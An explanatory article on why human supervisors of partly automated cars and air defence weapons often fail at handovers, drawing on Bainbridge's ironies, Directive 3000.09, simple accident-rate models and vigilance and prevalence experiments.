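# Human supervision of partly automated cars and air defence weapons: how handovers fail

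## What supervising an automated car or weapon involves

In human supervision of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches, ready to correct or stop it. Airlines, power stations and factories have worked this way for decades. Since the mid-2010s, millions of drivers have also supervised cars that steer and control their own speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. Armed forces use a similar arrangement in air defence. A missile battery or a ship's gun can find, identify and shoot at an incoming threat faster than a crew could by hand, while an operator at a console can stop the weapon.

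Human supervision is appealing because the machine does the routine work and the person catches its mistakes. But someone with almost nothing to do for hours may do the remaining job badly, leaving manufacturers, commanders and the public relying on a safeguard that offers little real protection. Researchers call the moment when control passes from machine to person a handover.

### Who watches and who acts in an automated car

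SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale that most manufacturers and regulators use for automated driving. The scale runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything with at most warnings and momentary help, to Level 5, where the car could drive itself anywhere a person could. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who has to watch the road and who has to act when something goes wrong.

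At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in unprompted. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, which can make it feel like a more advanced system, but they must still watch the road.

At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic in good weather, and the driver may look away. When the car issues a takeover request, the driver must resume control within a set time. A Level 4 car, such as one of Waymo's driverless taxis, does not need anyone inside to take over. If a sensor fails or the weather turns bad, it brings itself to a safe stop.

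The levels of driving automation describe how work is divided between driver and car, not how skilled the car is. A Level 2 system may attempt busy city streets while a Level 3 system manages only a motorway queue. The difference is that the driver has to spot the car's errors at Level 2 and not at Level 3.

Test cars do not fit the SAE scale well. SAE assigns a level according to what the developer intends the finished system to do, so a prototype robotaxi can count as Level 4 even while a paid safety operator sits behind the wheel. That operator has to watch the road continuously and brake or steer when the software gets something wrong, and may get no warning. In practice this is the Level 2 driver's job, and it was the job of the operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Unlike an ordinary driver, a safety operator has training and an employer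 who can check on the work, which ought to help. But the operator may do nothing else for a whole shift, which ought to make the job harder, and the software is by definition unfinished.

### Weapons that wait for approval and weapons that fire unless stopped

Discussions of weapons usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the machine can take it, and a human on the loop, who can stop a machine that otherwise acts on its own. The crew of Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, can choose either kind of mode. The distinction also applies to cars. A Level 2 driver is on the loop because the car carries on until the driver intervenes. But if the car changes lanes only after the driver confirms with the indicator, the driver is in the loop for that manoeuvre.

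Neither phrase is a term of American policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, before the policy's last known revision, points out that the policy does not require a "human in the loop" and never uses the expression. The governing document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sorts weapons by who selects the target.

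A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. The weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. The category is close to "in the loop" but not identical to it, because a homing missile that an operator launches at a chosen target counts as semi-autonomous even though nobody approves what it does in its last seconds.

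An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are a subset designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This official definition describes on-the-loop supervision, the arrangement that matters most for air defence.

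Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and from three before they enter service. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, but materiel means equipment, including aircraft, so a target may well have a crew. The department has therefore waived its most senior review for the weapons whose operators have the least time to supervise them. It has a sensible military reason, because a ship under missile attack cannot wait for a slow human. The exempt weapons must still meet the department's general rules on testing, training and displays. For example, an operator's screen must clearly show which actions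 the system will perform and which are left to the operator.

The exemption has grown. In the 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense wrote "human-supervised" instead of "operator-supervised", and allowed such weapons for the static defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 version also allows them for networked defence, in which the weapon may stand some distance from the base it protects, and for the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment.

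By December 2026 a new text may have replaced the directive's 2023 wording. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The article also criticises people for routinely conflating "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised".

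Under that wording, a weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design gives the operator the *ability* to intervene in time, regardless of how often operators manage to do so. The White House similarly defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". SAE's Level 2 requires the driver to watch, and a car remains Level 2 however badly its drivers do so. These definitions all describe a role, and whether people can fill it is a separate, empirical question.

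### Silent failures and takeover requests

The word "handover" covers two tasks that make quite different demands on a person.

One of the supervisor's tasks is to notice silent failures, which are automation errors that come with no warning, so only a watching human can catch them. Suppose a Level 2 car fails to register a stationary lorry ahead, and nothing on the dashboard changes. The driver has to be looking at the road, see the lorry, realise that the car should have started braking by now, decide that it is not just braking late, and then brake. Each step takes time, and deciding whether the car is just late can take a lot of it, because the driver can't at first see any difference between a car that is about to brake and one that isn't.

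The other task is to respond to a takeover request. The car detects that it is reaching its limits and alerts the driver with a chime or a flashing light, so the driver doesn't have to spot the problem. Resuming driving is difficult because the driver has to look up from a phone or a film, work out where the other cars are and why the car made the request, and steer or brake sensibly before the time runs out.

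A driver might respond well to takeover requests but be very bad at noticing silent failures, so we can learn little about silent failures from an experiment on takeover requests. A car can also request a takeover only if it detects a problem. If a Level 3 car fails silently, nobody is responsible for noticing, because the driver is allowed to look away. Level 3 makes sense only if such failures are very rare.

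Both tasks have counterparts in weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. This works much like a takeover request, and it too helps only when the system can detect that it has reached a limit. A wrong identification is a silent failure. If the software classifies a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, the console may well alert the operator that the system is about to fire, but it would show the same alert for a real missile, so the operator has no signal that the system has made a mistake. The result can be fratricide, the military term for killing one's own or allied forces by mistake.

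### Vigilance decrement, complacency and bias

Psychologists have names for three ways a supervisor can fall short. Vigilance decrement means detecting fewer rare signals the longer one watches. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a long time. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gives no alert, despite other available information to the contrary.

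Someone proofreading a 200-page contract with a spell-checker can fail in three ways. The first is vigilance decrement, where after an hour and a half she misses a kind of misprint she caught easily in the first ten minutes. This could happen without a spell-checker. The second is complacency, which can occur even when she is fresh. Because the spell-checker has worked well for months, she skims the pages it left unmarked and never properly reads the line with the mistake. This is complacency only if the spell-checker misses enough errors to make skimming unwise; if it almost never missed one, skimming would be reasonable. The third is automation bias, where she reads the line but leaves "form" where it plainly needs "from" because the spell-checker hasn't underlined it. It is also automation bias if she accepts the software's suggestion to change a client's unusual surname into a common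 noun when the correct name is printed at the top of the page.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A rest break might help the tired proofreader but would do little for the trusting one. The distinctions are also hard to draw from the outside. To tell which of the three caused a driver to fail to brake for a lorry, an investigator needs to know where the driver was looking, how long the car had been driving itself, and how it had behaved on earlier trips.

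### The question in testable form

Critics often say that a nominal supervisor, someone who has the title and does little supervising, gives the worst of both worlds. The phrase can mean at least three things:

- Supervised automation is worse than a human doing the job alone.
- Supervised automation is worse than the machine doing the job alone.
- Supervised automation is worse than both.

Two quantities connect these claims. The miss rate is the share of the machine's dangerous errors that the human supervisor fails to correct in time. A harmful override is a human intervention that causes an accident the machine would have avoided. If every uncorrected error ends in a crash, then

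supervised crashes = (machine errors × miss rate) + harmful overrides.

A supervised car can be safer than the same car alone but more dangerous than a human driver, or the reverse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that over a certain distance a human driving alone would crash 4 times, while a crude automated car would make 100 errors that each cause a crash unless a supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses only 10 per cent of them reduces the total to 10 crashes, far fewer than the car would have alone but two and a half times as many as the human. Suppose a much better car makes only 2 such errors over the same distance. Its supervisor catches one and misses the other, but also causes 2 crashes by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment. The total is 3 crashes, which is fewer than the human would have alone but more than the car would.

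If the machine and the way it is used stay the same, adding a supervisor makes things worse only if harmful overrides outnumber the errors the supervisor catches. An inattentive supervisor who never intervenes would then be useless but harmless. That assumption is shaky, though. A company may put a less reliable car on the road, or a commander may switch a battery to automatic fire, because a person is there to catch mistakes. If that person then catches few of them, adding a supervisor has done harm even without a bad override.

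For weapons, "worse" has to count losses both from firing wrongly and from failing to fire. An operator saves lives by stopping the system from shooting down a friendly aircraft, but may cause deaths by stopping it from shooting down a real missile. The definition of failure in Directive 3000.09 reflects this, since minimising risk there does not mean "never engaging targets".

Evidence on these questions comes from theory, laboratory tasks, driving experiments, data on cars in everyday use, and investigations of individual accidents. All of these kinds of evidence exist for cars. Experimenters can stage a failure in a simulator or on a test track and count how many drivers miss it, but the drivers know they are in a study. Crash statistics cover real driving but usually lack a fair comparison, because almost nobody lets a Level 2 car drive unsupervised. Investigators can reconstruct a crash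 almost second by second, but they seldom see the errors that drivers caught in time, so they can't calculate how often drivers miss them. For air defence weapons, most public evidence comes from investigations of individual accidents. Wartime engagements are few, armed forces keep much of the data secret, and the best-documented cases are those in which a crew shot down the wrong aircraft.

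## Why a human supervisor may add little: the theory

Engineers often automate a task because people do it slowly or make mistakes. If they then rely on a person to supervise the machine, that job may be harder than the original one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but most of her reasoning also applies to cars and weapons.

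### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks people are unreliable will try to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks he knows how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, whether or not people are good at them. Bainbridge called these tasks "an arbitrary collection". They usually amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted in *Artificial Stupidity*, a Breaking Defense article on failed handovers, that when designers don't know how to do something, they hand control back to the human, who may have no chance of success.

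Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. When experienced plant operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do the work may have become a beginner again. Takeovers also usually happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

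Operators need to know how a plant behaves to diagnose a fault. They learn this by controlling the plant and seeing how it responds, and they lose the knowledge if they don't use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

The operator also lacks a current picture of what is going on. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once after watching passively has very little information to act on. A driver who looks up from a phone has only seconds to get a feel for the road, although traffic is quicker to read than a chemical plant.

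Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm could monitor instead, but somebody would still have to notice if it failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. Her claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" is too strong, because in laboratory studies people tend to miss more signals as a watch goes on but rarely miss all of them.

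Even a supervisor who pays perfect attention may be unable to check an automatic controller's decisions. A company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors and decides faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This problem affects missile crews more than drivers. A driver can see a stationary lorry at least as well as the car can, so a Level 2 driver's problem is a lack of attention or time. A missile crew cannot recalculate the path of an incoming warhead in the seconds available, so Bainbridge's phrase "an impossible task" is almost literally true for them.

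The skill-loss argument also applies more to air defence crews than to drivers. Most people who own a Level 2 car still drive by hand for part of nearly every trip, so their steering and braking probably don't decay much. Air defence crews have no such daily practice at fighting real air battles. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Yet carmakers sell Level 2 systems to anyone with a driving licence.

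Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, some of which point the other way. In one experiment she cited, a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a simple system better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, which was more complex. Bainbridge gave good reasons to expect supervisors to miss a lot, but she did not estimate how much they miss or compare accident rates with and without them.

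### The dangerous middle ground and the unsafe valley

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation, a phrase he credits to the design researcher Donald Norman. Machines in this middle ground handle unusual or ambiguous situations too badly to run alone. People can't reliably make up for this, because they are poor at sustained watching and slow to regain their grasp of events. Hawley expects automation to stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

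Hawley also makes a narrower claim, that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Taken literally, this means the crew catches none of the system's errors, so its supervision is useless but does harm only if somebody relies on it.

For cars, the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues described an "unsafe valley" of automation, in which safety may dip before it rises on the way from manual to fully automated driving. The name comes from the "uncanny valley" in robotics, a dip in people's comfort with robots that look almost human. *Automated Vehicles*, an essay by Flemisch and four co-authors on the blog of the academic publisher De Gruyter, describes a car at each edge of the valley. The near edge is a partially automated car whose drivers wrongly believe it needs little or no attention. The far edge is a more capable car that lets the driver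 look away but has no adequate way to bring itself to safety if the driver can't take over, for instance because of a medical emergency. Flemisch and his co-authors don't think the valley is a reason to stop developing automation, and they say researchers have already found safeguards that can bridge it.

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, take the claim to be that intermediate levels of automation, where a person has to monitor the car, may be more hazardous than the highest levels. That is plausible, but the highest levels describe a finished driverless car, which is a different and much better machine than the supervised car. So the valley, if it exists, means that a supervised car can be more dangerous than a human driver and more dangerous than some future car, not that it would be safer without its driver. Hawley's middle ground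 has the same limit, since he says that current machines still need people at critical points.

### A simple model of supervised accidents

A little algebra separates these claims. Write L for the machine's dangerous errors, m for the supervisor's miss rate and f for harmful overrides, and the earlier formula for supervised crashes becomes

supervised accidents = L × m + f.

The machine alone has L accidents, because every uncorrected error again counts as an accident. A human driving alone has h accidents. All of these quantities except m are per million miles. The model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented.

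Let h = 2, L = 20 and f = 0. The machine alone is then ten times as dangerous as a human driver. A supervisor who misses 2 per cent of its errors brings the total down from 20 to 0.4, a fifth of the human rate. One who misses 30 per cent brings it down to 6, three times the human rate. The break-even point is a miss rate of 10 per cent (h divided by L). Anyone who misses more than that would be safer driving without the machine, even if they prevented most of the accidents it would otherwise cause.

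A supervisor who does fairly well at each stage of catching errors can still fail to correct about 30 per cent of them. Suppose a driver is watching the road during 90 per cent of the car's errors, recognises 80 per cent of those in time, and responds correctly to 95 per cent of the ones she recognises. She corrects about 68 per cent of all the errors and fails to correct the other 32 per cent.

So far we have held m constant, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that it will change as the machine improves, because a better machine gives its supervisor less practice and less reason to watch. In the table, the supervisor gets steadily worse as the machine improves from row to row.

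| Machine's errors (L) | Miss rate (m) | Supervised accidents (L × m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 |

The figures in the last column rise and then fall, which is Flemisch's valley. At the worst point, the supervised car is more dangerous than a human driver, even though the car itself is four times better than the one in the top row. But in every row, the supervised car does at least as well as the same car alone.

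Total risk rises only if m grows by a larger factor than L falls. If the machine makes a quarter as many errors, the miss rate has to more than quadruple before total risk rises. Because m cannot exceed 100 per cent, a supervisor who already misses 30 per cent of errors can get only about 3.3 times worse. Any machine that improves by more than that must reduce the total. The danger of an increase is greatest where supervisors start out very good, because someone who misses 2 per cent could become fifty times worse.

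A driver who watched just enough to keep the risk constant would let m rise exactly as fast as L fell, and the total would not change. The total goes up only if she thinks the car is better than it is, or can't keep watching even when she tries. Either could easily happen. With L = 20, the car makes one accident-causing error every 50,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,500 miles a year, all of it with the system on, would meet one about every four years. She would see smaller mistakes more often and learn something from them, but she could easily go several years without seeing an accident-causing error and conclude that the car doesn't make them.

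Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments as indirect support. It found that the side effects of automation, such as poor human performance when the machine failed, grew with the degree of automation. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, not how often it gets the work wrong, which is L. The finding makes it more likely that m rises as cars take over more of the driving, but it doesn't show whether m rises faster than L falls.

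### How supervision could be worse than both

Harmful overrides are most likely to outnumber the errors a supervisor catches when the machine makes few errors. Suppose the machine alone would have 1 accident (L = 1) and a human alone would have 2. If the supervisor misses half of the machine's errors (m = 0.5) and causes 2 accidents by intervening (f = 2), the total is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 accidents, more than either the human or the machine would have alone.

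An f of 2 is high for a car, because a few interventions scattered over a million miles would have to cause as many accidents as a person would have by driving the whole distance. An f of 1 seems a more realistic worry. The total would then be 1.5, and the supervisor would make a good car worse, though still better than a human driver.

People do override machines that perform better than they do. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system make mistakes discount or override its advice even though it outperforms them. They add that studies tracing automation bias to excessive trust have almost entirely ignored this opposite tendency. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She also quoted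 an earlier observation that people left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy, which is a bad time for someone out of practice to take control.

In air defence the problem could be more serious. Hawley warns of operators who are "too closely on-the-loop", trusting the machine too little to give it as much freedom as the situation requires. A crew that insists on checking each target in a large salvo of ballistic missiles could be overwhelmed and suffer losses from missiles that the system would have shot down on its own.

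Even if the supervisor never makes a bad override, a supervised machine can do worse than both an unsupervised machine and a human driver if the designer builds a weaker machine because a person will be there. Suppose a company would have reduced L to 5 before letting its car drive unsupervised, but leaves it at 20 because someone will be behind the wheel. If that person misses 30 per cent of the errors, the total is 6, compared with 5 for the machine the company would otherwise have built and 2 for a human driver. Uber made a similar choice when it switched off automatic braking functions in its test cars and relied on the operator to brake.

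The comparison here is with a machine that nobody built. In the car actually on the road, the supervisor prevents 14 out of 20 accidents and looks like a valuable safeguard. Whether she has made things better or worse depends on what the company would have done without her. It might have improved the car, or it might have kept it off the road, in which case people would have continued to drive themselves, with an accident rate of 2.

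Ben Green made a similar argument about regulation in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight required, so the policies create a false sense of security and legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. In the model, a regulator who assumes a miss rate of 2 per cent will approve the crude car, expecting 0.4 accidents per million miles. If the true miss rate is 30 per cent, the car will have 6, fifteen times as many.

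Green wrote about government decisions, where an official may have hours or days to review a recommendation, so his evidence cannot provide a miss rate for drivers or missile crews. His point about incentives applies to them more easily. Hawley describes a long-standing requirement for "positive human control" over automated air defence systems. In his experience, nobody has clearly defined it, and developers and commanders consider it satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the console. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard when American government bodies use artificial intelligence.

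### The case for an imperfect second check

A mediocre supervisor can still be useful. Safety engineers routinely add a second check that they know is imperfect, because an accident then requires both checks to fail. If the car and an attentive driver each fail to handle 1 hazard in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 in 10,000.

The car and the driver are unlikely to fail fully independently, since low sun or fog can blind both a camera and a person. But the driver can still prevent accidents. Suppose the car fails on 1 hazard in 100, and the driver also fails on half of those. Both then fail on 1 hazard in 200, so the driver halves the number of accidents. As long as harmful overrides are rare, a supervisor who catches any of the car's errors is useful. Even one who misses 90 per cent of them would cut 20 accidents to 18.

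The overlap may be modest because people and software have different weaknesses, which is what a designer looks for in a backup. People tend to crash because they are tired, drunk, distracted or driving too fast, and software does not get tired or drunk. But software may fail to classify an oddly shaped trailer that any driver would recognise at a glance. A supervisor can also prevent errors, which the model leaves out, by turning the system off in heavy rain or not using it on a confusing stretch of road.

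The value of m also matters less as machines improve. Once L falls below h, a supervised car is safer than a human driver however inattentive its supervisor is, provided she causes few accidents herself. On this view, nominal supervision is dangerous mainly during a transition, and a society that got through it quickly might accept the danger.

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an automatic alarm and the person who responds to it as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold where the alarm itself performs best, trading missed faults against false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the alarm and the person together. A very sensitive alarm may catch nearly every fault but go off so often that a busy operator stops checking properly. They concluded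 that designers could make large gains by taking the operator's workload into account when choosing the threshold. However, the model concerns operators who receive an alert, so this remedy does not apply to silent failures, in which the machine has not detected anything.

The redundancy argument is right about a fixed machine with a supervisor who rarely does harm. It is weakest in assuming that the car doesn't affect the driver's failure rate. The 1 in 100 in the example assumes an attentive driver. After an uneventful year with the system, the same driver may become less attentive and miss far more.

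### When a person or a machine should respond

Counting accidents treats all errors as equally bad. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a more general way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. For each candidate, their method needs the probability of missing a real failure and the probability of a false alarm. It also needs the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how common failures are in the first place. The better candidate is the one with the higher expected value. If correct decisions cost nothing, that means the lower value of

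expected cost = p × (chance of a miss) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (chance of a false alarm) × (cost of a false alarm),

where p is the probability that a failure is really present.

In another example with invented numbers, 1,000 of a million occasions involve a real failure. A machine misses 1 per cent of the failures and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other occasions, which makes 10 misses and about 20,000 false alarms. A person misses 30 per cent of the failures but gives a false alarm on only one in a thousand of the other occasions, which makes 300 misses and about 1,000 false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the machine's errors do as much harm as about 21,000 false alarms and the person's as much as about 31,000, so the machine should do the job. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful, the same errors do as much harm as about 20,000 false alarms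 for the machine and 4,000 for the person, so the person should do it.

Patriot's automatic mode used firing logic adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that degree of automation reasonable for Safeguard, because commanders in a nuclear war would tolerate very high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered, misidentification is much more likely, and a false alarm can mean shooting down a friendly aircraft. Similar logic could therefore be a poor choice for Patriot even if it suited Safeguard.

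The method can also compare modes of automation, so a designer could add "machine with supervisor" as a third option beside the person and the machine. However, the supervisor's detection rate is hard to estimate. Someone who detects 99 per cent of hazards while driving may detect far fewer while watching a car that has made no serious mistake for a year, and the calculation should use the lower rate.

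## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable machines

During the Second World War, radar operators missed signals on long watches, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Breaks, shorter spells of work and feedback on results each improved performance, and amphetamines did so for a while.

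A drop of that size matters, but it wouldn't make a good supervisor useless. Mackworth's watchers also had no machine to rely on, so his results concern vigilance decrement, not complacency.

### Complacency on a simulated flight deck

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment for the US Navy in which 24 adults did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised four gauges. Software normally corrected any fault on the gauges. When it missed one, it failed silently. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting needle and press a key.

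Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. In one group, the software caught 14 of the 16 in every block for half the people and 9 in every block for the other half. In the other group, it switched between those two levels from block to block. The people with the changeable software soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults the software missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in a 1993 paper on what appears to be the same experiment, report that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

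Within the constant group, there was no significant difference in supervision between people whose software missed 7 faults in 16 and people whose software missed 2. This does not fit well with the idea that supervisors become less attentive as their machine improves, because the important factor in this experiment was whether the machine's reliability stayed the same throughout. Parasuraman and his co-authors suspected that complacency would also be a problem with software that was at least 99 per cent reliable, but they did not test any software close to that level.

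The experimenters told participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Participants may have neglected the monitoring partly because they were following that last instruction. This can't explain the difference between the groups, though, because both heard the same instructions.

For cars, the contrast between one task and three may be the most useful result. A Level 2 driver who only watches the road resembles the participants who only monitored the gauges, and who did well, while a driver who is also answering messages resembles those with three tasks. But the single-task sessions were short, and something went wrong every few minutes, which would help keep anyone alert.

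### Why people miss rare events

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are not tired and have no machine to rely on. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. Half the clips contained a hazard in one session, and only 4 per cent did in another. The 16 participants in the main experiment missed hazards more than twice as often when hazards were rare.

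The explanation lies mostly in how people decide, not in how well they see. Someone who gets a brief, ambiguous glimpse of a road needs a cut-off for how suspicious it must look before she calls it a hazard. The expected-cost method of Sheridan and Parasuraman implies a best cut-off. If correct answers cost nothing, she should answer "hazard" when the glimpse is at least

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

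times as likely to come from a dangerous scene as from a safe one, where p is the share of scenes that contain a hazard. If both mistakes cost the same, this threshold is 1 when half the scenes are dangerous, 24 when 4 per cent are, and 99 when 1 per cent are.

Observers can miss a much larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. In the standard model, an observer's level of suspicion follows two overlapping bell curves, one for safe scenes and one for dangerous scenes, and she reports a hazard when her suspicion passes a cut-off. If the peaks are two standard deviations apart and she sets the cut-off to make the fewest errors, she misses about 16 per cent of hazards when half the scenes are dangerous and about 72 per cent when only 4 per cent are, even though she can tell the two kinds of scene apart equally well in both cases. Real participants shifted in the same direction.

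On a real road, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. If it did 24 times as much harm, the best threshold at 4 per cent prevalence would return to 1, and a rational driver would miss no larger a share of hazards than when they were common. In the experiment, either kind of wrong answer only brought up the word "incorrect" on a screen, so participants had little reason to prefer false alarms to misses. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much rarity affects someone whose own life is at risk.

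Several follow-up tests make the effect hard to dismiss altogether. It persisted when Kosovicheva and colleagues let people correct their answers, in case they had pressed the wrong key. It grew when only 1 per cent of clips contained a hazard. Explaining the effect to people beforehand did not prevent it.

*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined the same data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards. But in the main experiment, rarity still raised the miss rate for the most dangerous quarter by 12 percentage points, at least doubling it, compared with a rise of 32 points for the least dangerous quarter. The results at 1 per cent prevalence are less certain, because each person saw only about half a dozen hazards.

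The effect of rarity also depended on feedback. It was much smaller when the experimenters never told people whether they were right, and intermediate when the experimenters reported only missed hazards, which is closer to what a driver learns from a near-collision.

In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland and colleagues (2014) asked people in a driving simulator to report every motorcycle or bus they saw, and they were slower to notice whichever kind was rare. Professionals also miss rare targets. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, screening misses perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of breast cancers, and rarity may account for about half of those misses.

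Hazards are rare, and a reliable machine handles most of them, so those that need a human are even rarer. If the supervisor adjusts her cut-off for stepping in to how often she has had to do so, a better machine will make her slower to believe that she is needed.

### Whether more automation makes its failures worse

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a job a machine does. It rises when the machine takes on later stages of the job, which run from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also rises when the machine does more within a stage, for instance by acting unless a person objects instead of offering a list of options.

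In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that a higher degree of automation helps while the machine works but hurts more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Lu and colleagues cited as indirect support for an unsafe valley.

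Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with better performance, −1 if every increase goes with worse performance, and 0 if there is no pattern. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after people had to take the task back, across nine. Both correlations were stronger in experiments where the more automated condition crossed from analysing information to choosing an action, averaging +0.68 and −0.90.

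These correlations are between ranks, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size. A machine that doubled recovery time and one that lengthened it by a tenth could both produce a correlation of −1. The −0.90 comes from only a few experiments, and most participants across all 18 experiments were students.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the effect carries over to real control rooms. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they described four studies that had disillusioned them. They then tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not significantly harm the crews' handling of failures,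 and it improved the crews' awareness of the situation on the researchers' own measure. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer support kept working, and one would expect good support to help operators deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself breaks or gives wrong instructions. The awareness measure also tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It did not measure routine performance, which is half of the predicted trade-off. Finally, operators did report feeling further out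 of the loop with more automation.

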